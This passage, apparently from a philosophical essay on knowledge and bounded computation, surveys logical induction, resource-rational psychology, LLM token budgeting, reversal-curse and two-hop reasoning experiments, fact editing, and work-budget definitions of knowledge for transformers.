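2. It combines them into a single large trader, in which later traders and larger budgets have less weight. One more trader joins the mixture each day.
3. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and half as much on each day after that.

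The large trader is a mixture of all the efficient traders, and it can never gain more than a dollar in total. If any efficient trader could gain without limit, its share of the mixture would make the large trader gain without limit too, so no efficient trader can.

The third step relies on requiring traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change. The statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" shows why. If its price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, the program would have no safe price, but if the trader's orders change smoothly, there must be some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

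### What a logical inductor learns

The single requirement that no efficient trader exploits the prices has many consequences:

- **The prices settle down.** If the price of a statement rose and fell forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability.
- **They run ahead of proof.** Suppose an efficient program lists theorems one after another. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, even if the prover will take far longer to reach it.
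- **They reflect statistical patterns.** If no efficient method predicts distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- **They leave room for doubt.** If the prover's axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its price settles strictly between zero and a dollar.
- **They cope with self-reference.** The price of each day's version of the statement about its own price approaches 50 cents.

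In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues compared the second property to G. H. Hardy's reaction to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who sent him striking formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it. An agent in the logics of the preceding sections cannot do this, because it either derives a statement or does not.

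The same property applies to whether a program ever stops, which no procedure can decide in general. If all the programs on an efficiently generated list eventually stop, a logical inductor comes to assign a high probability to their stopping. If none ever stops, it comes to assign a low probability to their stopping within any given computable time limit.

### Why nobody uses the algorithm

These statements apply to the long run, not to any particular day. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor.

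There is also no general computable formula for how long to wait. Suppose there were one that gave, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of a dollar. One could then test any statement by searching for a proof while checking its price against the formula for smaller and smaller margins. If the statement is a theorem, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below a dollar, so the check will eventually find the price outside a margin after the day the formula gave. The test would therefore decide whether any statement is a theorem, which no procedure can do in general.

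The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To set one day's prices, it tries one possible price list after another until it finds one that works against the mixture of traders. It cannot focus its computation on the statements that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, which a designer with limited computation would want to know.

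The result does establish that there is a coherent standard for uncertainty about mathematics that a computable reasoner can meet. Before 2016 it was reasonable to doubt this, because some attractive sets of requirements are impossible for any program to satisfy in full.

### Learning to choose without omniscience

Logical induction assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. Oesterheld and colleagues developed a related theory of choice. In one of their examples, an agent can take a sure payment of 0.6 or a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and take the better option. Nobody can compute that digit, and it seems rational to take the 0.6, since the digit looks like a coin toss with an expected value of 0.5.

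No theory can say how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, they argued, so they asked only that an agent learn to choose well over a long series of decisions. For each decision the agent makes a choice and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

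- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

Suppose the agent faces this choice repeatedly, with a new digit each time. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. The payment always yields that amount, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.6 or above. By the first condition, the agent must then earn at least 0.6 on average. If it cannot predict the digits, it must take the sure payment almost every time to do so. If the sure payment were 0.4 instead, a hypothesis that recommended the digit and promised just under 0.5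 would lead the agent to bet on the digits.

An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its funds. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.9 from the digits loses about 0.4 each time it wins, and soon has too little left to win again. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that bad luck doesn't exclude it permanently.

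The theory also covers a choice that a logically omniscient agent cannot make consistently. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this decision, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. If it knew it would take the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it should switch. But if it knew it would take the second, that option would be worth 0, so it should take the first. An agent that learns by auction finds that it gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it comes to take the first almost every time.

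Oesterheld and colleagues proved that an agent can meet their conditions using only slightly more computation than its hypotheses use, and that it needs more except in trivial cases. So an agent cannot be rational, in this sense, with respect to every hypothesis as complex as itself. They gave up bounded optimality's requirement that the agent perform well immediately, which lets them say how to build it. As with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the limit, so they do not protect an agent that makes a single important decision.

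### Are people efficient with limited minds?

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and only narrowly beat Garry Kasparov, who by a common estimate could examine about three a second. Psychologists have used the value of computation to explain how people manage with so little of it. In resource-rational analysis, a method that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, a researcher specifies the problem a person faces, the mental operations available, and the time and effort each takes. The researcher then works out the best way to use those operations, taking that time and effort into account, and compares it with what people do.

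Anchoring is a well-known example. When people estimate a quantity, their answers stay too close to whatever number they started from. Suppose that a person's first guess is wrong by 16, that each adjustment halves the error, and that each adjustment costs 1.5 in effort. The total loss is the remaining error plus the effort:

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total loss if each costs 1.5 | Total loss if each costs 3 |
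|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 9.5 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 13 |

The best policy is to stop after three adjustments, which leaves the estimate off by 2 in the direction of the first guess. If the penalty for each adjustment is 3, the best policy is to stop after two. A bias that looks irrational can therefore result from using effort well.

Critics object that a researcher can choose the constraints to fit the data. If someone stops after two adjustments, we can call this optimal by assuming a penalty of between 2 and 4 for each one, and if the person stops after one, we can assume a higher penalty. A researcher who also has enough freedom to choose the mind's operations can make almost any behaviour optimal for some hypothetical mind. Revising the assumptions when predictions fail is even part of the method.

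The objection is much weaker when researchers control the penalties for time and errors. In two experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues varied these penalties separately. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher. This supports the idea that people respond to what they lose by thinking longer. It is weaker evidence that they respond optimally, since a person with a crude rule such as "hurry when time is short" would change in the same direction. A stricter test would measure what people lose by thinking longer in one task and use that to predict their exact behaviour in another.

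### Can language models budget their own effort?

The same trade-off applies to language models that reason at length before answering. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes time and money to generate. In 2024 *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* introduced a way to train models with a reward based on the value of computation, which rises with the quality of the answer and falls with the amount of reasoning used.

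In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested whether models can plan such use of computation across many tasks. They first had each model attempt every problem once, and recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. They then showed the model a pool of about 30 problems and gave it a token budget. In the main test, the budget was half the tokens the model had used on the whole pool. The model had to decide which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allow for each, without seeing the recorded token counts or attempting any of the problems while planning.

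They scored each plan against the recorded results in two ways. With advisory allocations, each problem uses its recorded number of tokens until the budget runs out. With binding allocations, a problem counts as solved only if the model allowed it enough tokens, and the whole allowance is deducted from the budget either way. A score of 0 is the average for random orderings, and 1 is the score of the best possible plan.

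Here is a small case with a budget of 75 tokens:

| Problem | Recorded tokens | Solved? | Tokens allowed in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Yes | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | Yes | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | No | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | Yes | Not attempted |

With advisory allocations, the plan solves problems 1 and 2, which is the best possible result, so it scores 1. With binding allocations, it solves only problem 2, because 15 tokens are too few for problem 1. This is fewer than the 1.08 problems a random order solves on average, so the plan scores −0.09.

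Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and a broad set of expert questions. The mean score was 0.10 with advisory allocations and −0.60 with binding ones, and the advisory score was higher in 118 of 120 comparisons. Extended reasoning generally helped models solve more problems but did not consistently improve their plans.

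The score of −0.60 looks worse than it is. A negative score does not mean that a model allocates tokens worse than chance, because the random orderings always use advisory allocations and so never lose a problem through a bad token estimate. The recorded attempts are also fixed, but a model that knew it had 15 tokens left might have written a shorter solution. The models named in the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, are well behind the strongest systems of autumn 2026.

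Other results show that the models do allocate their budgets badly. When the researchers kept each plan's choice and order of problems but divided the budget equally among them, the plans recovered 57 per cent of the difference between the advisory and binding scores. Giving each problem its recorded usage plus a fifth recovered 89 per cent. Binding scores were also negative in 66 of the 71 pools that contained only problems the model had already solved, so the main fault there was misjudging how much of the budget each problem needed, rather than failing to recognise which problems were too hard.

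In a separate test, the researchers mixed in questions that nobody could answer from the information given. The ten models tested in both modes left out an average of 26 per cent of these questions without extended reasoning and 47 per cent with it. When every question was unanswerable, the best plan was to allot no tokens, but two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, still allotted tokens to nearly all of them.

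## Does what a language model knows depend on how it was stored?

Suppose a language model's training text includes the sentence "Lift 3 is the lift beside the loading bay", and the model can now answer correctly when asked where lift 3 is. Newell's account implies that it also knows which lift is beside the loading bay, because both answers express the same fact, and his slogan "Representation = Knowledge + Access" separates the fact from its encoding. Critics reply that a trained network has weights (the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts) instead of stored sentences, and that these weights may produce one answer but not the other. In that case, we can't say what the network knows without saying how training stored it.

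Since 2023, researchers have tested this by teaching models invented facts, which lets them control exactly what a model has read about each fact and in what form.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, on sentences about them. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts.) For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. A further 30 appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be reversed. The researchers wrote 30 versions of each fact in each order it appeared in, and tested the model with new wordings:

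| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model might have learned something about the reverse direction even if it answers incorrectly. Berglund and colleagues therefore measured the probability the model assigned to the correct name, given the description. In 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3, they found no significant difference between that probability and the probability of a random name.

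GPT-3 did not have this trouble when the fact was in its prompt, the text a user gives the model. When told that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* and then asked who composed it, models of all four sizes scored 97 to 100 per cent. They could make the inference from a fact in the prompt but not from one in their weights.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a model only for predicting the next piece of text. Training on a sentence that starts with "Uriah Hawthorne" adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the symphony from his name, but doesn't require it to predict his name from the symphony.

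They also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 per cent of the time. When they asked for a child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4 had read, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals.

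*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid inference. For example, we cannot infer from "Tom Cruise is an actor" who "an actor" refers to. But each of Berglund and colleagues' descriptions fits only one person, so the reversed statement does follow, and the model would count as knowing it under a knowledge-level description.

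### Memorised text that can't answer questions

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model can use a fact it has memorised word for word. They generated 100,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of all of them, fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked about the other half.

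With one biography per person, always in the same order, the model predicted the start of each fact in the text with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions. The facts were the same in every version of the training text, but the way the text presented them made an enormous difference:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
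| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers that read a piece of information from a network's internal activations. They fed the model a biography and checked at several points whether a probe could identify the person's employer. When the model had been trained on a single fixed biography per person, the probe was correct about 2 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. When the model had been trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always correct even before the text had mentioned any of the six facts.

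The model with one biography had therefore linked the employer to the preceding text (someone born on this date, in this city, who went to this university) and not to the person. It did best on birth dates, with 33 per cent correct, because the birth date always came straight after the name.

A defender of Newell could point out that the model could still retrieve the employer. Having memorised the biography, it could presumably start from the name, recite the first four sentences and reach the employer in the fifth. In Newell's terms, the model has the knowledge but needs a lot of computation to access it. But the fine-tuned model had to answer immediately, and its weights did not link the name directly to the employer.

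The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half the people in the original training, the model reached 86.6 per cent accuracy on questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Rewriting only some people's biographies also improved answers about the rest, so the models were learning a way of storing facts that carried over to people with just one biography. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and also treats varied text as crucial for knowledge rather than memorisation.

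Models could make only limited use of even well-stored facts. In Part 3.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li describe models that could output everyone's birth month perfectly. After fine-tuning on 25,000 examples, these models still couldn't classify the birth month of a person outside those examples as even or odd unless they generated the month first. Models could also output a full birth date but struggle to output the year alone.

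### Two facts learned separately

A robot whose knowledge base contains "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" can combine them to work out where Russ's spouse was born. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether language models can do this without writing down the intermediate step. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 pairs of invented facts like these. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts.

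All four models recalled the separate facts. They also did well on the new combined questions if they could first write that Russ's spouse is Hay, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

One possible explanation is the way a network stores facts. A language model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers. If layer 20 supplies "Hay" as Russ's spouse but layer 10 holds Hay's birthplace, the model arrives at "Hay" too late to look up where she was born. With facts spread randomly across the layers, though, about half the pairs should be in a usable order, and the models should answer about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama's earlier layers on the marriages and its later layers on the birthplaces to put the facts in the right order, but it still performed at around chance level. They suspect that the network represents Hay differently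 when she is the answer to one question than when she is the starting point for the next.

The same kind of inference sometimes succeeded when the facts reached the model differently. Llama scored above chance when both facts were in the same training document, or in the prompt among facts about ten other couples. It also had some success when it had learned one of the facts in its original training. For example, the researchers taught it that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. On questions of this type, it recalled over 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones, and answered roughly 20 per cent of the questions that required both. If it could answer only when it recalled both facts, it combined them about three times in ten.

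Balesni and colleagues warn against reading too much into either result. A model may fail because the experiment is artificial, or appear to succeed because its training data contained the answer.

### Do reasoning models have the same problem?

Most of these experiments used models from before 2025 and required immediate answers. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can reason at length before it answers. They taught it facts about 350 invented categories, modelled on facts such as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" but using made-up words. They then trained it to search its memory in writing, rewarding correct answers to 974 questions.

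The trained model answered questions that combined two facts about as well as a model with all the training documents in its prompt. It did almost as well on a second set of invented facts, which it had been trained on but not trained to reason about. A rival method, which added inferences from the facts to the training text, did not help on the second set.

Pure reversals remained difficult. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity questions, plain fine-tuning failed completely even with 16 attempts at each. Written reasoning helped, but the model still did much worse than one with the facts in its prompt.

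| Task | Facts in the prompt | Facts in the weights, immediate answer | Facts in the weights, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a fact | Nearly 100% (GPT-3) | About 0% (GPT-3) | Above zero, well below the prompt (Gemini) |
| Combine two facts learned separately | Above chance without written steps (Llama) | Chance level (Llama) | About equal to the prompt (Gemini) |

In one successful reversal, the model was asked to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It listed fictional celebrities one at a time, recalled what each was known for, and moved on if the description didn't match. This method uses facts only in the direction the model learned them, from name to description. It is unreliable because the model has to produce the right name and then recall the description correctly. Chaudhry and colleagues had to train the model to produce names at random to help it with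 the first step.

None of these experiments tested the strongest systems of autumn 2026, which may do better. But the 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* still lists the reversal curse as a representative failure.

### One fact or two?

According to the survey, the proposed remedies all expose the model to both directions of a fact. Common facts usually appear in both directions already, because people write about them in many ways. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute the remaining problem to the many facts that rarely appear, even in trillions of tokens. They trained models on both ordinary and reversed text, keeping names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

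The reversal curse also depends on the training objective and the training data, so it is not inevitable in neural networks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, and 0 per cent for Llama, which learns only to predict the next token. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small next-token model's success rate on reversals from near zero to 50 per cent by changing the fine-tuning data.

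*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found evidence that a model can answer in both directions without having a single fact that it can use either way. The researchers trained models to reconstruct hidden parts of sentences about invented celebrities. On reversals, BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4 per cent accuracy, and Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right, reached 45.0 per cent. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the names, so that neither model had to predict a name from a description.

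Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activations for a fact and for its reverse. If a model stored the two as a single fact, their activation patterns should be close together, or at least related in some regular way. Instead, they were far apart. In Gemma, a classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that both models probably store a fact and its reverse separately. They tested only for linear relationships, so a more complicated link could exist.

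Newell could easily accept an agent that stores the same facts twice. A robot might list its lifts once by number and once by location, and an observer could describe what it knows without mentioning that there are two lists. But having two entries for a fact matters when the fact changes, because someone may update one and forget the other.

### Changing a fact and its consequences

Researchers can change a fact inside a model by adjusting selected weights. Kevin Meng and colleagues published a well-known method in 2022 that could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. According to Berglund and colleagues, these edits did not carry over to the reverse direction.

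Two groups tested other consequences of editing in 2023. Roi Cohen and colleagues collected 5,000 edits and checked whether related facts changed with them. If an edit gives a man a new brother, for instance, the two should have the same parents. The editing methods they tried did not change related facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues asked questions that combined an edited fact with another one. A model might correctly name the new prime minister after an edit, but still give the old one's wife when asked who is married to the prime minister.

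When a statement in a knowledge base of sentences is changed, a reasoner derives the consequences again from the new statement. The edited networks behaved as if they had stored many consequences separately, as the critics would expect. But these results are only moderate evidence against Newell. An engineer who changes a phone number in only one of a company's two databases will also get inconsistent answers, but that does not show that the company's information has no content apart from its storage. Weight editing changes the mechanism directly, so Newell would expect to need the symbol level to predict its effects. The reversal and biography experiments are harder for him to dismiss, because the models in those experiments learned by reading text.

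### Missing knowledge or missing access?

A defender of Newell can attribute all these failures to access. The prompt experiments show that the models can make the inferences, and the recall tests show that they have the facts. They fail to retrieve a stored fact where they need it, like Cherniak's Jones, who never combined a = b with b = c. People also recall some facts more easily in one direction, and most of us are slower at reciting the alphabet backwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no case where people fail as completely as GPT-3 did.

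The critic can repeat the old complaint that Newell's account predicts nothing because it can explain away any failure. GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. If we still say that it knew who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, it is hard to see what behaviour could have shown that it didn't. Newell's own definition does not count something as knowledge if it makes no difference to an agent's behaviour.

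The defender's best response is to say in advance what kind of access is missing. Suppose we claim that a model has a fact about a person but can reach it only from the person's name. Then the model should sometimes get from the fact to the name by going through names one by one. A model that had never read the fact should gain only lucky guesses from doing so. This makes the claim testable, and Gemini's search for the free-diver gives it some support.

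But to make this prediction, the defender had to mention the direction in which the model stored the fact. The experiments still allow us to describe what a model has learned, as Newell would, without describing its weights. They are evidence against predicting the model's answers from what it has learned alone, at least when it can't reason in writing.

### A test between the two views

A forecasting contest could settle much of this. Before anyone asks a model a set of questions, two forecasters predict which ones it will answer. One gets a list of the facts the model can recall, and predicts that it will answer any question whose answer follows from them in a step or two. The other knows only how often the training text presented each fact, in which order, in how many wordings, and in the same document as which other facts.

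The test has to use questions on which the forecasters disagree. Imagine 1,000 questions, of which 800 are about facts that the model read in both directions and 200 are reversals of facts that it read in only one. Suppose it answers 90 per cent of the 800 correctly and 30 per cent of the 200. The forecaster who relies on content expects success on every question and is right 780 times. The forecaster who relies on format expects failure only on the 200 reversals and is right 860 times. These totals are fairly close, but on the 200 questions where the forecasters disagree, the content forecaster is right 60 times and the format forecaster 140 times. If written reasoning raised the model's success on those questions to 60 per cent, the content forecaster would be right 120 times and the format forecaster 80.

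The existing experiments suggest that forecasts based on format would be more accurate for immediate answers, and that forecasts based on content would do much better when a model can reason in writing. Gemini combined facts that it had never practised combining, which a forecaster who looked only at its training questions would not have expected. But this comparison is made in hindsight. Researchers also chose many of their questions to expose failures, so the results don't show how often the two forecasts would differ on ordinary questions.

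A fair test needs a model whose training text is fully known. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) built something close to this. They filtered a large collection of web text down to material suitable for American elementary schools and trained a five-billion-parameter model on it from scratch. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on unfiltered text.

LittleLearner's abilities closely matched its training text. On mathematics problems for 13- and 14-year-olds, it solved fewer than half as many as the comparison model, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Making the model larger did not help with these problems, and further training on advanced material helped no more than further training on elementary material. These failures fit both views, because a model trained on text without algebra lacks the knowledge as well as the access. Its arithmetic is harder to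 reconcile with Newell's view. It was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit ones, although children need the easier skill to learn the harder one. Someone who thought the model knew long division would have predicted the opposite.

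## Does knowing include what still has to be computed?

The language models that Balesni and colleagues tested could state where Russ's spouse was born if they first wrote down who she was, but not if they had to answer immediately. If knowledge is closed under consequence, meaning that a system knows everything that follows from what it knows, the models knew the birthplace before they wrote anything, because it follows from two facts they could recall. A rival view is that a system knows only what it can produce within a work budget. On that view, the models knew the birthplace if the budget allowed them to write one more sentence first, but not if they had to answer immediately.

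Algorithmic knowledge and belief levels tie knowledge to a procedure or an amount of effort. A more recent definition makes the amount of effort explicit and applies directly to language models.

### Knowledge within a work budget

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, starts from the least work a system needs to perform a task to a required standard. An evaluator first decides what counts as work, for example computing steps or tokens, and how much extra information the system may receive, such as a hint. If w(λ) is the least work the system needs when it gets the most helpful input of length λ or less, and b is the work budget, then the system knows how to reach the standard exactly when

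w(λ) ≤ b.

One of Sunehag's examples is a search for a hidden string of digits. Suppose the delivery robot has to open a door with a code of 20 binary digits. It has a program that tests whether a code is right, and it tries the codes in order. The right code happens to be the last one. A hint consists of the first few digits, and each test counts as one unit of work:

| Digits in the hint | Tests needed |
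|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 512 |
| 20 | 1 |

With a budget of 1,000 tests, the robot knows how to find the code if it may receive 11 digits, but not if it may receive only 10. By closure, it knows the code in every row, because the testing program already determines which code is right.

Without a limit on extra information, the hint could be as long as the code, and any robot that can copy 20 digits would count as knowing the code. But even a short hint can give the robot too much credit, because the definition assumes the best possible hint, and only someone who already had the code could choose that hint. To find out what the robot can do unaided, the evaluator should set λ to zero.

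One successful run within the budget is enough to show that a system knows something. It is harder to show that it does not, because the system would have to fail with every permitted input. The figures in the table apply only to this robot's procedure, and a robot with a better procedure might need far fewer tests.

### How many tries?

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may answer correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Sunehag therefore adds a minimum probability of success and defines the reliable work budget as the smallest budget within which the system reaches it.

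He compares two versions of a model whose attempts all take the same amount of work. An attempt succeeds with probability 1/10 in the first version and 2/5 in the second. A controlling program checks each answer and stops at the first correct one. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ. The first version reaches 89.1 per cent after 21 attempts and 90.2 per cent after 22. The second reaches 87.0 per cent after four and 92.2 per cent after five.

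| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for 50% reliability | Attempts for 90% | Attempts for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 2/5 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

If we require 90 per cent reliability within ten attempts, only the second version knows the answer. Without the reliability requirement, the two could look the same. In Sunehag's example, one extra bit of input can make either version choose the right answer on its first attempt.

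Extra attempts help only if the system can recognise a correct answer. In another of Sunehag's examples, a program has to repair a line of code that should return the larger of two bits. Half of its suggested repairs are valid. If it makes two suggestions and tests each on all four possible inputs, it returns a valid repair with probability 3/4, the chance that at least one is valid. If it tests them only on the two inputs where the bits are equal, every suggestion passes, so it returns the first one, which is valid only half the time.

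At a given level of reliability, the time budgets for knowing two things separately may not add up to enough time for knowing both. Suppose the robot establishes p in one second with probability 0.9 and in eleven seconds otherwise, and the same is true of q, independently. At 90 per cent reliability, it knows each of them within one second. But it establishes both within two seconds only 81 per cent of the time, and it needs a budget of twelve seconds to establish both with 90 per cent reliability. Sunehag uses these figures for two stages of a task rather than two pieces of knowledge.

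### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. A longer text gives each layer more to process in parallel but adds no layers, so the number of sequential steps per token stays the same.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studies what this rules out. Earlier research showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve these problems, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that many simple problems lie outside this class.

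Suppose, for example, that a model reads a list of swaps between five lockers and has to say where a parcel ends up. If the parcel starts in locker 1 and the list is "swap 1 and 2, swap 2 and 5, swap 1 and 3, swap 4 and 5", the parcel moves to 2, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends in 4. A machine with five states, one for each locker, can follow a list of any length. If the usual conjecture is right, no transformer that answers immediately can do so for every length. But if the model may write down the parcel's locker after each swap, it can work out each new position from its last note and the next swap.

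Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of such writing. Here n is the length of the input:

| Steps written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need no more than logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and perhaps some others |
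| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, the second row allows about ten steps and the third about 1,000. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps, like the ten in the second row, would help solve. A transformer that takes a quadratic number of steps, about a million here, can determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, which a transformer that answers immediately probably can't do.

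The last row also implies a limit on closure. Deciding whether a statement follows from a propositional knowledge base is co-NP-complete. So unless P equals NP, no transformer can do it for every knowledge base, even if it can write a polynomial number of steps first. A transformer that must answer immediately probably misses many consequences that a simple program could find.

We can't tell from these results what a particular model knows. The limits apply to inputs of unlimited length, and a model may easily follow four swaps without writing anything. The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical.

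### Information that an observer can use

Claude Shannon's theory of information measures how much one thing reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, a message encrypted with a public key is no secret, because only one original message fits it. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed V-information, which measures how much a limited observer can use. V is the set of prediction methods available to the observer. The V-information that X provides about Y is

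(lowest average surprise at Y without X) − (lowest average surprise at Y with X),

where the observer may use only methods in V. If the observer gave probability p to what happened, the surprise is −log₂ p bits.

Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is on, and someone sets each switch by tossing a coin. An observer who can compare the switches always knows whether the lamp is on, so the switches give this observer one bit of information about the lamp. A second observer can only add a weighted score for each switch and convert the total into a probability. No choice of weights does better than predicting a probability of one half every time, so the switches give this observer no usable information. If a helper adds a third signal that shows whether the switches differ, the second observer also gets one bit.

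The third signal follows from the other two, so by closure it adds nothing. In Shannon's theory, too, processing a signal can never increase the information in it. Processing can increase V-information, because a calculation can put information into a form that the observer can use.

Sunehag's framework contains a related measure, in units of work rather than bits. He calls retained information "work-reducing" if it lowers the least work a system needs for a task. His example is a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell changes to 1 if it differs from the cell on its right, and to 0 if it does not. Starting from 1 0 1 1 0, we can work out the first cell after four steps:

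1. The first step gives 1 1 0 1.
2. The second gives 0 1 1.
3. The third gives 1 0.
4. The fourth gives 1.

This takes ten comparisons. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the first cell's final value depends only on its own starting value and that of the cell that many places to its right. Here those values are 1 and 0, which differ, so one comparison gives the answer, 1. For 1,024 steps, the shortcut replaces 524,800 comparisons with one, although the system still has to read along the row to find the second cell.

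By Dietterich's definition, an agent that discovers the shortcut has learned nothing, and neither has a mathematician who finds a fast way to factor large numbers. If we define knowledge using a work budget instead, we can say that the mathematician has learned how to read some encrypted messages. This seems to me a clear advantage of budgets over closure.

### Do models accept the steps they write?

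Under closure, a system that accepts some premises must also accept whatever follows from them. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, suggests measuring how nearly a language model meets this requirement for a given rule of inference, though the paper contains no experiments. If y follows from x by the rule, the model should output y after x with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. But this can't work when x has two different consequences, because the model can't give each of them a probability above one half as its next output. One would have to ask the model about each consequence separately.

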